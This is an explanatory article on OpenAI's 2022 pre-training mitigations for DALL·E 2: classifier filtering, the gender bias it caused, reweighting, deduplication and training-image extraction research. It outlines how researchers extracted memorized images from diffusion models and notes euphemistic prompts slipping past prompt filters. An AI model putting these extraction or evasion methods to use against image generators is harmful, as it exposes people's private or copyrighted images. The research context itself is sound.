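# OpenAI's 2022 post on filtering and deduplicating DALL·E 2's training data

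## DALL·E 2 and the filtering of its training images

*DALL·E 2 Pre-Training Mitigations* is a technical post by OpenAI about how it changed the training data of its image generator, DALL·E 2, to make the model safer. It is dated June 28, 2022 in OpenAI's blog index. Later papers usually cite it as Nichol (2022), after Alex Nichol, one of the researchers who built the model. It covers the removal of violent and sexual images, a gender bias that this removal made worse, and the removal of near-duplicate images, which earlier models had sometimes copied.

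DALL·E 2 turns a written description into a picture, which it learns to do from images paired with captions. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, describe a chain of models. CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model, turns images and captions into comparable lists of numbers, so that a photograph of a dog and the words "a dog" get similar lists. A second model learns to predict a matching image's list of numbers from a caption alone. A third learns to produce an image from that list by diffusion. In training, the developers add random noise to real images and the model learns to predict the noise. When a user asks for a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. This procedure does not separate wanted images from unwanted ones, so the model learns to match whatever images its developers give it. For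 the public version, those were hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet.

OpenAI announced DALL·E 2 on April 6, 2022, but let few people use it at first. OpenAI (2022) lists 200 artists, researchers and trusted users in the first group in its timeline. Vox, in *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), counted about 400 people, including employees and board members. It also reported that 23 outside researchers, who had looked for flaws in February, had recommended a limited release. One reason for limiting access was fear of disinformation. Another, according to Michigan Public (2022), was that company officials doubted their servers could handle the load. From May 18, OpenAI admitted up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list, and on July 20 it began to invite a million. It published its post on training data about three weeks before those July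 invitations began.

By then OpenAI also had safeguards on how people used the model. A prompt filter checks what a user types and refuses requests that break the content policy. After an image is generated, automated systems flag it if it looks suspect, people review the flagged images, and the company closes accounts for violations. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reports that users made over 3 million images in the first six weeks. The system flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations.

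Both safeguards leave the model's abilities unchanged. A pre-training mitigation is a safety measure that changes the training data before training begins, so that the model develops an unwanted ability weakly or not at all. This helps where a prompt filter is of little use. Users can ask for forbidden content in innocent words, such as "red liquid" for "blood", an example from OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). OpenAI also warned that a model trained on explicit images might produce one in response to a prompt that did not ask for it.

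### How the filter works

A classifier is a model that gives an image a score for belonging to a category, here "violent" or "sexual". The filter removes every image that scores above a chosen threshold. Recall is the share of harmful images that the filter catches, and precision is the share of removed images that are harmful. Lowering the threshold removes more images, which raises recall but usually lowers precision, because many of the extra images are harmless. The developers need a better classifier to improve both at once.

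OpenAI trained its classifiers in-house. Staff wrote a specification of each category, gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples for each, enlarged this set by active learning, and then ran the finished classifier over the whole dataset. The post does not include the specifications, so outsiders cannot tell how OpenAI distinguished, for example, a news photograph from a war from an image of graphic violence.

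A few hundred examples is very few compared with hundreds of millions of images, and labelling more at random would waste most of the effort. If one image in a hundred were violent, 1,000 random images would include about ten violent ones, and the classifier would probably have judged most of the other 990 correctly already. Active learning means choosing which images people should label next so that the classifier improves fastest. Bouchard (2022), in *How OpenAI Reduces risks for DALL·E 2*, reproduces OpenAI's diagram of the loop. The current classifier selects some unlabelled images, people label them, and the developers add the new labels to the old ones and can then repeat the process. OpenAI selected images in two ways.

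One technique was meant to reduce false positives, the harmless images that the classifier wrongly marks as violent or sexual. OpenAI set the threshold low enough for nearly 100% recall, which also produced many false positives, and had people label the flagged images. Most of these images were harmless, so most labels corrected a mistake. A beach photograph wrongly flagged as sexual, for instance, would go back into the classifier's training set as an example of a non-sexual image. The technique also reduced the number of disturbing images that labellers had to look at.

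Labelling flagged images could not reveal harmful images that the classifier missed, because those images scored below the threshold and the labellers saw only images that scored above it. The recall of nearly 100% does not rule out such misses, since OpenAI could compute recall only on images that already had labels. If the labelled set contained no paintings of battles, for example, a classifier that missed every such painting could still have perfect measured recall.

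OpenAI looked for these false negatives by starting with the harmful images it already had. It used cross-validation, in which developers split the labelled images into two parts, train the classifier on one and test it on the other. They test on separate images because a classifier tends to be right about those it trained on, which hides its weaknesses. OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, each with a different split, and picked out the harmful images that the classifier tended to mark as harmless. In a hypothetical set of 300 violent images, if four are pencil drawings and the rest are photographs, versions trained without the drawings will probably keep missing them, which points to a gap in the training data.

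OpenAI then searched its unlabelled images for the nearest neighbours of each missed example in a feature space, where each image is represented by a list of numbers and similar images lie close together. People labelled the results, and the harmful images became new training examples of the kind the classifier had been missing. Running on many processors in parallel, this stage took minutes instead of the hours or days it might have taken.

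The search still needs a labelled example to start from, so both techniques miss any kind of harmful image that resembles none of the labelled examples. The direct way to look for such images is to have people inspect a random sample of those that passed the filter, but OpenAI reports no such audit for DALL·E 2.

For the final run over the dataset, OpenAI again chose a threshold that favoured recall over precision. It reasoned that if the filter removes too much, developers can later train the model further on extra images, but if it lets too much through, they have to make the model forget, which OpenAI considered "much harder". OpenAI offered no experiment to support this, though researchers have since tested data filtering in language models, including Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. The ease of adding training later is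 also a weakness if anyone can download the model's weights, since outsiders could then teach it what the filter had kept from it. Users could not do this with DALL·E 2, which ran on OpenAI's own servers, but they could with the small public version of its predecessor.

### The filters in the GLIDE paper

That predecessor was GLIDE, OpenAI's image generator of December 2021, and OpenAI wrote that it had reused GLIDE's approach to filtering. OpenAI did not publish the type of classifier it used for DALL·E 2 or any error rate for the finished filter, but the GLIDE paper gives both for its own filter. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, trained a main model with 3.5 billion parameters and released a smaller one with 300 million, which was trained only on filtered data. Because they were releasing the weights, they chose different filtering targets from those OpenAI later used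 for DALL·E 2, and aimed to remove all images of people, along with violent objects and hate symbols.

OpenAI built the people filter by first labelling several thousand random images by hand. They used CLIP to turn three crops of each image into lists of numbers, then averaged the lists. They fitted a support vector machine, a standard classifier that draws a boundary between two groups of points, to these averages. Then they shifted the boundary until the false negative rate fell below 1% (a recall above 99%). An early version missed some people who stood in poor light or behind obstacles. Using a CLIP model that divided the image into smaller patches fixed every such failure they had noticed.

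The violence filter more closely resembles the one for DALL·E 2. Nichol and colleagues used CLIP to search the dataset for words such as "weapon" and "violence", collected a few hundred positive and negative examples, and trained a similar support vector machine. They then labelled a few hundred more images near its decision boundary, repeated this several times, and again tuned the result to a false negative rate under 1%. Their active learning was simpler than the 2022 version because it targeted only images the classifier was unsure about, whereas the later cross-validation could also find harmful images that the classifier had confidently classified as harmless.

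Nichol and colleagues then tried each of these two filters on a separate batch of 1,024 images and found no misses. This result is good evidence for the people filter but rather weak evidence for the violence filter, because a random batch would contain fewer violent images than images of people. If the batch was a random draw and 30% of it showed people, the people filter was tested on about 300 relevant images and caught them all, so its true recall is unlikely to be much below 99%. If violent images made up 1% of the batch, the violence filter was tested on only about ten, and a filter with 75% recall would catch all ten about one time in eighteen.

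Hate symbols were even harder, because a search of the dataset found very few. Nichol and colleagues used a search engine to collect pictures of the swastika and the Confederate flag, and trained a classifier on them. They expected it to have a strong American and Western bias, and thought other hate symbols probably remained in the data.

They also red-teamed the released model by writing prompts meant to make it misbehave. None produced a recognizable image of a human being. This is more persuasive than the batch of 1,024 because it tests the outcome the filter was meant to achieve. Other biases remained: the prompt "toys for girls" produced more pink toys and stuffed animals than "toys for boys", and "a religious place" tended to produce images resembling a church. The model also drew an orange triangle and a recycling symbol less faithfully than a model of the same size trained on the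 full dataset, although no filter had targeted either. Nichol and colleagues suspected that the smaller dataset was the cause.

One of their experiments bears directly on DALL·E 2. They plugged the released model into a public program in which a CLIP model trained on unfiltered data steers the image as it forms. The combination could produce some recognizable facial expressions and hateful imagery. The same CLIP model did about as well when it steered another public image generator, so the release probably gave bad actors little they didn't already have. But the result means that an unfiltered component can restore part of what filtering removed from another component. DALL·E 2 has a CLIP model built in, and OpenAI's post contains no comparable experiment on it.

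### The cost of a low threshold

A hypothetical example shows the effect of favouring recall on a large dataset. The dataset contains 500 million images, 1% of which are harmful, and the filter has a recall of 99% and removes 5% of all images.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 4.95 million | 20.05 million | 25 million |
| Kept | 0.05 million | 474.95 million | 475 million |
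| Total | 5 million | 495 million | 500 million |

About 80% of the 25 million removed images are harmless, so the filter's precision is about 20%. The filter misses 1% of the harmful images, which leaves 50,000 in the data because the dataset is so large. Their share has dropped from one in 100 to one in 9,500. Precision falls as harmful images become rarer. If they made up 0.1% of the data and the filter still removed 5% of all images, about 98% of the removed images would be harmless.

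OpenAI acknowledged that it had removed roughly 5% of its dataset and that most of the removed images did not violate its content policy. The violating images that the filter caught therefore made up less than about 2.5% of the dataset. OpenAI gave neither the recall of the final filter nor the number of harmful images in the original data, so the number the filter missed is unknown.

OpenAI considered the loss of these images a real drawback and hoped that better filters would let it recover some of them. It loosened its broad filters for DALL·E 3 in 2023, partly for this reason. The removed images turned out not to be representative of the rest. If they had been, losing one image in twenty, most of them harmless, would arguably have been acceptable in 2022 for a model with hundreds of millions to learn from.

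### The test with a filtered and an unfiltered model

Recall and precision cannot show whether a model can still learn to draw violence from some tens of thousands of leftover images. Finding out requires training a model and looking at the images it produces. OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with the same hyperparameters (the settings that govern training), an unfiltered model on the data before filtering and a filtered model on the data after it. Because the developers had changed only the data, they could attribute a consistent difference between the two models' images to the filter.

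This design was cleaner than the one in the GLIDE paper, where Nichol and colleagues compared their released model with one of equal size trained on a largely different set of images. That comparison mixed the effect of the filters with the effect of the image source.

As OpenAI expected, the filtered model "generally produced less" explicit or graphic content when asked for it. OpenAI does not report rates for either model, the number of prompts or who judged the images. The description would fit a fall from 90% of such requests to 80%, or to 1%. The test therefore supports the claim that filtering reduced explicit output, but does not show by how much. OpenAI also did not run the test on DALL·E 2 itself. The image-producing part of DALL·E 2 was close to GLIDE in design, so a similar effect is likely, though its size could well differ.

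The only concrete example uses the prompt "military protest", which does not ask for violence. According to the post's caption, as quoted by Bouchard, the filtered model almost never drew guns for this prompt. OpenAI included a sample from the unfiltered model for contrast. The filter worked in the sense that it visibly changed what the model drew, but a gun in a soldier's hands is not graphic violence. The most likely explanation is the filter's low threshold. A filter that removes many harmless images in order to catch the violent ones will also remove many ordinary pictures of armed people, and the model then learns that soldiers at a protest are unarmed. Some users would welcome that, but a newspaper illustrator would get a false picture of the scene.

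OpenAI also unexpectedly found that, for some prompts, the filtered model generated fewer images of women than the unfiltered one.

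## Gender bias caused by the filters, and the reweighting that reduced it

The clearest example was the prompt "a ceo", for which OpenAI's unfiltered model drew more men than women and the filtered model drew almost only men. OpenAI had already reported in April 2022 that filtering out sexual content led to fewer images of women overall. It had wanted to remove sexual content partly because such content can harm women disproportionately. Vox said the result harmed women in another way, by erasing them.

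Bias in a generated picture can come from the original data, the filtering, or the way the model generates the image. If most executives in the original photographs are men, a model will learn that, and OpenAI thought this explained most of the imbalance in the unfiltered model. Filtering adds further bias, called filter-induced bias, when it removes more images of one group than of another. The procedure that turns a prompt into a picture can then exaggerate whatever the model has learned. OpenAI's reweighting addressed only filter-induced bias.

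### What the filters removed

OpenAI suggested two causes, both of which could apply. Women may appear in sexualized contexts more often than men in the original data, so even a perfectly accurate filter would remove more images of women. Bias in how OpenAI defined the categories or built the classifiers may also have led them to flag harmless images of women.

Later research makes a bias in the classifiers more plausible. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, ran three widely used classifiers on two sets of harmless photographs. In the worst case, a classifier wrongly flagged 18.5% of the images of women and 0.66% of the images of men. Many of the women were eating, playing sports or posing for the camera. The gap varied a lot, and for one classifier on one set it almost vanished. The worst classifier was a small neural network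 on top of CLIP features, which is close to the design of GLIDE's filters. OpenAI has not released the DALL·E 2 filters, so outsiders cannot test them the same way.

To measure the effect on its own data, OpenAI compared how often words such as "parent", "woman" and "kid" appeared before and after filtering in the captions, which the filters had not used. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. With hundreds of millions of captions, chance cannot explain the difference. The count is only a proxy, since a caption that gives an executive's name and company may contain neither word.

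### Why the CEOs were almost all men

The caption counts confirm that the filters removed proportionally more images of women, but the difference is too small to explain the CEO result by itself. If "woman" and "man" had been equally common in the captions before filtering, 86 captions with "woman" would remain for every 94 with "man", and the share of "woman" would fall from 50% to about 47.8%. If 20% of the CEOs in the original data were women, the same removal rates would reduce their share to 18.6%. To reduce it to 2%, the filters would have had to remove about 92% of the pictures of female CEOs.

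OpenAI did not discuss this gap, so any explanation is inference. The filters may have removed images of women at a much higher rate in some contexts than in others. The 14% is an average over every caption containing "woman", and the rate for women in offices could be quite different. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Agnew and colleagues, 2024) found such variation in another kind of filter, which uses CLIP to discard images that match their captions poorly. Captions with words such as "career" or "technology" passed that filter more often when they also mentioned men rather than women, by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

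Classifier-free guidance, a technique that makes images follow the prompt more closely, may also have contributed. At each step of removing noise, the model makes one prediction with the caption and one with an empty caption. The difference between them is what the caption contributes, and the program multiplies it by a number called the guidance scale:

guided prediction = prediction without caption + scale × (prediction with caption − prediction without caption)

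At a guidance scale of 1, the result is the model's ordinary prediction given the caption. A higher scale exaggerates whatever sets images with that caption apart from images in general. If pictures of CEOs show men more often than other pictures do, guidance will exaggerate that difference.

Nichol and colleagues found that people preferred guided images, and they used a guidance scale of 3 for many of GLIDE's samples. They also found that, for the prompt "a religious place", guidance at that scale strengthened the model's bias toward church-like buildings. That model was trained on data without people, so the result is not direct evidence about gender.

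A simplified calculation shows how uneven filtering and guidance could combine. In theory, guidance at a scale of 3 cubes the ratio of women to men among CEOs and divides the result by the square of the ratio among people in general. Suppose women make up half of all people in the original data and 40% of the CEOs. Suppose also that the filter halves the ratio of women to men among CEOs, and elsewhere changes it only as much as the caption counts suggest.

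| Share of women among generated CEOs | No guidance | Guidance scale of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 40% | 23% |
| Filtered model | 25% | 4% |

The inputs are invented, and real models follow the theory only approximately. But the right-hand column fits OpenAI's description: more men than women before filtering, and almost only men after it. If the filter had removed women at the same rate among CEOs as everywhere else, guidance would not have enlarged the filter's effect on the ratio, because guidance exaggerates only how images of CEOs differ from other images. So uneven filtering is probably a necessary part of the explanation.

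### Deriving the weights

OpenAI wanted a largely automatic method that would not require anyone to choose which features to correct, so it did not manually give slightly more weight to every image with "woman" in its caption.

Reweighting makes some training images count more than others. Training adjusts the model to reduce its error on each image, so doubling the error for one image has much the same effect as including that image twice. OpenAI illustrated this with a dataset of half cats and half dogs, from which a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. If the dataset started with 100 of each, 50 cats and 25 dogs would remain, and counting each remaining dog twice would restore the balance.

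More generally, the correct weight for a kind of image is its share of the unfiltered data divided by its share of the filtered data. Cats went from 1/2 to 2/3, so their weight is 0.75. Dogs went from 1/2 to 1/3, so theirs is 1.5. A dog image still counts twice as much as a cat image, and only that ratio affects the balance between them.

With hundreds of millions of varied photographs, nobody can list every kind of image and count it. OpenAI adapted a solution from Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*: train a classifier to predict which of the two datasets an image came from, and turn its probability into a weight. The developers draw equally from both datasets. If a kind of image has share u in the unfiltered data and share f in the filtered data, then

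P(unfiltered | image) = u / (u + f)

P(filtered | image) = f / (u + f)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels the common denominator:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image) = u / f

For a dog, the classifier should give a probability of 0.6 that the image came from the unfiltered data, so the weight is 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, as before. In OpenAI's example, an image with a probability of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. Since the filters kept about 95% of the whole dataset, a weight of 4 would mean that they kept only about 24% of the images of that kind.

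Choi and colleagues combined a large biased dataset with a small one that they treated as more representative, and used weights to make a celebrity-face generator's output more like the smaller dataset. This reduced bias by an average of up to 34.6% compared with simpler methods. OpenAI instead aimed to match its unfiltered data, which had its own biases.

### Why the classifier had to be simple

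The reweighting would not have worked if the classifier had been too accurate. A classifier that learned exactly which images the filters remove would assign all of those images to the unfiltered dataset, but they are no longer in the training data to receive a weight. It would not distinguish between the images that remain, because each occurs once in both datasets and makes up a slightly larger share of the filtered one, which is 5% smaller. Every remaining image would therefore get the same weight, 0.95, and the bias would not change.

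The classifier has to group each surviving image with similar images that the filters removed, so OpenAI used a linear probe on top of a small CLIP model. A linear probe only multiplies the model's features by fixed numbers and adds the results. It can detect that the filters removed many pictures of women on beaches, for example, without reliably predicting whether they would remove a particular one. The remaining pictures of this kind then get higher weights.

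Reweighting cannot restore a kind of image that the filters removed completely, because there are no images of that kind left to weight more heavily. If OpenAI's filters had removed every picture of breastfeeding, for example, the probe could only have raised the weights of somewhat similar pictures. OpenAI did not discuss this limit. Choi and colleagues avoid it by assuming that every kind of image in one dataset can also occur in the other.

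The weights could also partly undo the filtering. A violent image that the filters missed resembles the ones they caught, so the probe may give it a high weight. In the earlier hypothetical dataset of 500 million images, the filter missed 50,000 of the 5 million harmful ones. A classifier that recognized harmful images as a group, but could not tell the missed ones from the caught ones, would give each missed image a weight of 95. Together, the missed images would make up 1% of the weighted training data, the same share that harmful images had before filtering.

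OpenAI's probe was probably too crude to go that far. Still, GLIDE's violence filter also used CLIP features, so those features carry information about violence, and some increase in weight seems likely. Comparing how often the model produced explicit images before and after reweighting would test this, but OpenAI reported no such comparison.

### How well the reweighting worked

OpenAI trained its filtered model further with the new weights. On the biased examples OpenAI had found earlier, the model then behaved much more like the unfiltered one, though OpenAI gave no counts of men and women. It also repeated the caption count, multiplying each occurrence of a word by the weight of its image. For most of the words it checked, the change caused by filtering became smaller.

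For "man" and "woman", the reductions became 1% and −1%, where a negative reduction is an increase. These figures are probably in the wrong order, because the post gives the earlier reductions alongside them as 14% for "man" and 6% for "woman", the reverse of what it gave before. If so, "woman" ended up 1% below its original frequency and "man" 1% above. In either order, the gap between the words shrank from 8 percentage points to 2. If the two words had begun equally common, each would now make up between about 49.5% and 50.5% of their combined uses.

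This is good evidence that the weights corrected the dataset as a whole. It is weaker evidence about particular prompts, because women in offices could still be too rare even if the average looks right. The original counts could not explain the CEOs for the same reason. The captions are also not a fully independent check, because CLIP learned its image features by matching images to captions.

Even a perfect correction would only have returned the model to the bias of the original data, so it would still have drawn more men than women for the prompt "a ceo". OpenAI said it aimed to undo only the bias that filtering had added, and described bias in the original dataset as a difficult problem outside the scope of the post.

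### Later attempts to reduce bias

On July 18, 2022, three weeks after the post, OpenAI addressed the remaining imbalance by making DALL·E 2 produce more varied people when a prompt described a person without giving race or gender. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely after the change to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. If that compares the shares of users who said so, the share before the change was at most about 8%.

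OpenAI did not explain the technique, but users soon worked it out. Offert and Phan (2022), in *A Sign That Spells*, report that Andy Baio gave DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" and got people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". The system was adding words to users' prompts. In New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022), an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the system did this when a prompt was "underspecified", with weights based on the world's population.

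Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford told New Scientist that this was a "sticking plaster". The Daily Beast's *Image generators like DALL-E are mimicking our worst biases* objected that it left the root cause, the training data, unchanged. Offert and Phan wrote that OpenAI "did not fix the model but the user". The model had indeed not changed, but the added words did make the pictures more varied, as Offert and Phan acknowledge, and addressed a bias that OpenAI had deliberately left alone in its June reweighting.

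In The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023), Bill Howe of the University of Washington called the filtering ham-fisted. He suggested that developers either balance the numbers of sexualized images of men and women or remove all such images. Removing them all would still take out more images of women than of men if the original data sexualizes women more often. Balancing the numbers would avoid some of that loss, but would leave sexualized images in the training data.

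In 2023, OpenAI changed the filters for DALL·E 3, partly to reduce the bias against images of women. It made the broad filters for sexual and violent images less strict and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery. OpenAI described this as lowering the threshold, which would normally remove more images, but the training set grew, so the broad filters must have removed fewer. Keeping more images in the data reduces the need for reweighting, which compensates for images already removed. OpenAI published no new caption counts, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

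In early trials of DALL·E 3, the people in the images tended to be white, young and female. This finding covers all the images of people that users requested, so it does not show that the bias had reversed for prompts such as "a ceo". OpenAI responded by having ChatGPT rewrite vague prompts to describe more varied people. On an internal test of such rewriting, better instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0. A further rewriting step would have raised it to 77.1, but OpenAI left that step out at launch, citing speed, performance and user experience.

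Rewriting a user's prompt can also introduce bias. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* describes 20 DALL·E images for the prompt "a successful person" that reflected a stereotype of success as white, male and young. It attributes this partly to the detailed prompts that the system wrote from the user's three words.

Researchers outside OpenAI have found that filters with different purposes also change who appears in a dataset. Hong and colleagues studied a CLIP filter that keeps the 30% of image-caption pairs whose image and caption match best. They applied it to DataComp's CommonPool, a public collection of images from the web, and used Amazon's face-analysis software to estimate gender in about 11,000 images with a single face. There were 42.1% more male faces than female faces before filtering and 63.9% more afterward, so the female share fell from about 41% to 38%. The decline was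 largest for older women, while girls and very young women passed the filter more often than males of the same age. The filter was also more likely to exclude captions with words such as "lesbian" and "transgender".

Some filters remove children from training data to prevent a model from combining the concepts of children and sexual content. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) found that this also made it harder to generate young women from the prompts "woman" and "mother". As with OpenAI's filters, the filtering affected people whom the developers had not meant to remove.

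OpenAI has not published comparable figures for its current image generator. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports in detail how often the system blocks forbidden prompts and pictures, but includes no measurements of gender or racial bias and does not describe any filtering of the training data.

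## Near-duplicate images and the copying of training data

OpenAI also changed DALL·E 2's training data to stop the model from copying images in it. Internal predecessors of DALL·E 2 had sometimes reproduced training images verbatim. OpenAI wanted DALL·E 2 to make original images by default, and it saw legal risks in copies, which might infringe copyright or violate the privacy of people in photographs.

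A model regurgitates a training image when it outputs a near-exact copy of it. A model has memorized an image when it stores enough about it to be able to reproduce it, whether or not it ever does. Searching a model's output can therefore prove memorization but cannot rule it out. Imitating a style is different, since a new harbour scene in the manner of a living painter need not match any one painting. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) makes a similar distinction for faces. Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's public image generator, can draw a recognizable Barack Obama, but the paper does not count the picture as a copy because no training image was close enough to it.

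### The first search for copies

OpenAI had a trained model generate images for 50,000 captions from its training data, then sorted the results by visual similarity to each caption's training image. Staff inspected the closest matches by hand and found a few hundred true copies, a rate below 1%. OpenAI still wanted to reduce that rate to zero.

In a smaller test in 2021, OpenAI ran 30,000 training captions through the small GLIDE model that it released. None of the closest pairs it inspected was a faithful reproduction, but larger models tend to memorize more.

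Almost all the copied images were simple vector graphics, which contain little information and are probably easy to memorize. All the copied images also had many near-duplicates in the training data, meaning images that look almost the same but are not identical files. OpenAI gives the example of a drawing of a clock showing one o'clock, with near-duplicates showing two o'clock, three o'clock and so on. A program searching only for identical files would miss these. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, reports that almost a third of the two billion images in LAION-2B, the public dataset behind Stable Diffusion, are near-duplicates. About 500 million are identical at the file level.

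OpenAI confirmed with a nearest-neighbour search that every copied image had near-duplicates. Deduplication, which keeps one image from each group of near-duplicates, later removed almost a quarter of the dataset. This suggests that at most about half of all images had near-duplicates, since the share would be about half if every group were a pair and lower if groups were larger. A few hundred copied images would therefore not all have had near-duplicates by chance.

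The same figures suggest that the model did not copy most images with near-duplicates. If OpenAI judged similarity by about the same standard throughout, roughly 12,000 or more of the 50,000 captions belonged to images with near-duplicates, and the model copied only a few hundred. Something besides duplication must have affected which images the model copied.

### How OpenAI found the near-duplicates

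OpenAI used a neural network to judge which images looked alike. Comparing every image with every other would take about 125 quadrillion comparisons for 500 million images (500 million × 500 million / 2). OpenAI thought this was possible on a large computing cluster, but found a method that needed much less computation.

OpenAI first sorted the images into clusters of similar images and then looked for near-duplicates only within each cluster. With 1,024 clusters of equal size, each would contain about 488,000 images, and the total would fall to about 122 trillion comparisons, roughly a thousandth as many. This method misses some near-duplicates because they fall into different clusters. If the clock showing one o'clock is in one cluster and the clock showing two o'clock is in another, the program never compares them. On a small subset of the data, the method found 85% of all duplicate pairs.

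To find more duplicates, OpenAI clustered the images several times, each time using a different random subset to set the cluster boundaries. A pair separated in one clustering could then share a cluster in another. OpenAI settled on five clusterings and compared each image with the others in all five of its clusters. This found 97% of duplicate pairs on a subset of the data, and would still need about 1/200 as many comparisons as checking every pair.

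The five clusterings tended to miss the same pairs. Together they missed 3% of pairs, about 400 times the 0.008% (0.15⁵) expected if each had independently missed a random 15%. A likely reason is that less similar images lie further apart in feature space, so a cluster boundary is more likely to fall between them. Additional clusterings would then have found the remaining pairs only slowly.

Missing 3% of the pairs may matter less than it appears. Twelve versions of a clock form 66 pairs. If the program misses two, the other 64 still connect all twelve images, so it can reduce the group to one image. Large groups, which are the most likely to cause copying, are therefore hard to overlook.

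### The effect on image quality

The size of the reduction surprised OpenAI, and many of the near-duplicates differed in meaningful ways. A series of similar clock images may lead a model to memorize one clock, but it may also help the model learn to draw different times of day. OpenAI therefore trained two models with the same hyperparameters, one on the full dataset and one on the deduplicated dataset, and had people compare the models' images. The raters slightly preferred the model trained on the deduplicated dataset.

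As with GLIDE, OpenAI showed people two images and asked them to choose the more realistic one or the one that better matched a caption. It usually collected 1,000 comparisons per question for GLIDE but gave no figures for the deduplication test. With 1,000 comparisons, a split of 52% to 48% could easily be chance. The result is good evidence that deduplication did no great harm. It is weaker evidence for OpenAI's suggestion that the redundant images had been hurting performance, though Webster cites a similar result, in which researchers removed about half of another public dataset without making a CLIP model trained on it worse. Neither result shows whether a model can still draw a clock at the right time, which was OpenAI's original worry.

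### What zero copies in 50,000 shows

OpenAI trained a model on the deduplicated data, repeated its search with 50,000 training captions, and found no copies. It then compared each of the 50,000 generated images with the entire training dataset, in case the model had copied an image that belonged to a different caption, and again found none.

If a model copies at a rate p, the chance of seeing no copies in 50,000 images is (1 − p)^50,000, which is 5% when p is about 0.006%. OpenAI could therefore be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in about 17,000. If the first search found 300 copies, the rate had fallen at least a hundredfold, a large improvement for someone who types an ordinary training caption and asks for one image.

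In its documentation for the April 2022 preview, OpenAI made the stronger claim that its mitigations ensured the model could not be used to directly generate exact matches for training images. A random search cannot establish that. Suppose a model could reproduce 1,000 of its 500 million training images. A random sample of 50,000 captions would have only about a 10% chance of including one of them. Someone trying to extract training images would instead choose the most promising captions and generate hundreds of images for each.

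The search could also miss partial copies, such as a copied logo in an otherwise new scene. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) points out that nearest-neighbour methods flag images that closely match one particular training image. OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation that the model might still reuse details of real images, including people's clothing and backgrounds.

### Deliberate extraction

Nasr and colleagues tried to extract training images from Stable Diffusion. They took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated training images and generated 500 images for each, 175 million in total. A model normally produces a different image each time it starts from different random noise, so if at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, the researchers treated them as a likely memorized image and checked them against the training data. This turned up 94 images that met their numerical threshold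 for a near-identical copy, and inspection by eye raised the total to 109.

That is about one success per 3,200 captions, even though the researchers chose the captions most likely to work. Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-copies in the training data. This fits OpenAI's explanation, but the researchers searched only among heavily duplicated images, so they had little chance of finding many others.

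A recognizable person was the main subject of 58% of the copies, and 35% came with an explicit copyright notice restricting their use. OpenAI's concerns about privacy and copyright were therefore realistic, at least for a model trained without removing near-duplicates.

Nasr and colleagues then attacked Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, and extracted 23 of the 1,000 most-duplicated images. They also tried 500 outliers, images unusually different from the rest of the data, and extracted three that occurred only once. The same approach extracted nothing from Stable Diffusion, even with 10,000 outliers. The researchers attributed the difference to Imagen's larger size, longer training and smaller dataset.

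The three unique images are the clearest evidence that duplication is not the only cause of copying, because no deduplication method would have removed them. OpenAI's models may also have been prone to copying unique images. GLIDE's main model, with 3.5 billion parameters, was closer in size to Imagen than to Stable Diffusion, which had 890 million. Outsiders could not check DALL·E 2 in the same way because OpenAI released neither its weights nor its training data.

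A model can also compromise privacy without copying anything. In tests on small models trained for the purpose, Nasr and colleagues correctly identified 71% of the training images, while mistaking 1% of other images for training images. If a dataset consisted of patients' scans, learning that someone's scan was in it could breach that person's privacy.

### Deduplication in other models

OpenAI compared its findings with research on language models, where duplicated text also leads to copying. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* that deduplication made models output memorized text ten times less often. Results for image models have varied much more.

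Nasr and colleagues deduplicated CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny images, by removing 5,275 of them. They generated about a million images before and after deduplication, and the number of training images they could recover fell by only 23%, from 1,280 to 986. A plausible reason is the dataset's small size, since developers typically go through a small dataset many times in training, which repeats every image even if the data contains no duplicates. The researchers expected deduplication to work much better on large datasets.

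In 2024, the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 tested whether removing near-duplicates reduces copying, using a clustering method based partly on OpenAI's. They trained two models of the same design, one on data with only exact duplicates removed and one on data with near-duplicates removed as well. They then ran the extraction attack on both, again with 350,000 captions and 500 images for each. Removing the near-duplicates reduced the number of probable copies by a factor of five, which is the best evidence that near-duplicates, and not just identical files, cause copying. But some probable copies remained, so OpenAI probably found none partly because its test was easier.

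Some of the remaining copies may be what Webster calls "template verbatims", which match a training image except in one region that varies, such as a shop's photograph of a room that appears online with many different carpets. Webster extracted 71 exact copies and 45 template copies from the first version of Stable Diffusion, and 4 exact copies and 21 template copies from the second, whose developers had deduplicated the data. The two versions differ in other ways too, so deduplication may not account for the whole change. Still, the number of template copies fell much less, probably because the deduplication treated a room with a red carpet and the same room with a blue one as different images. OpenAI's method may have caught more of these, since it counted clocks showing different times as near-duplicates.

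### The role of captions

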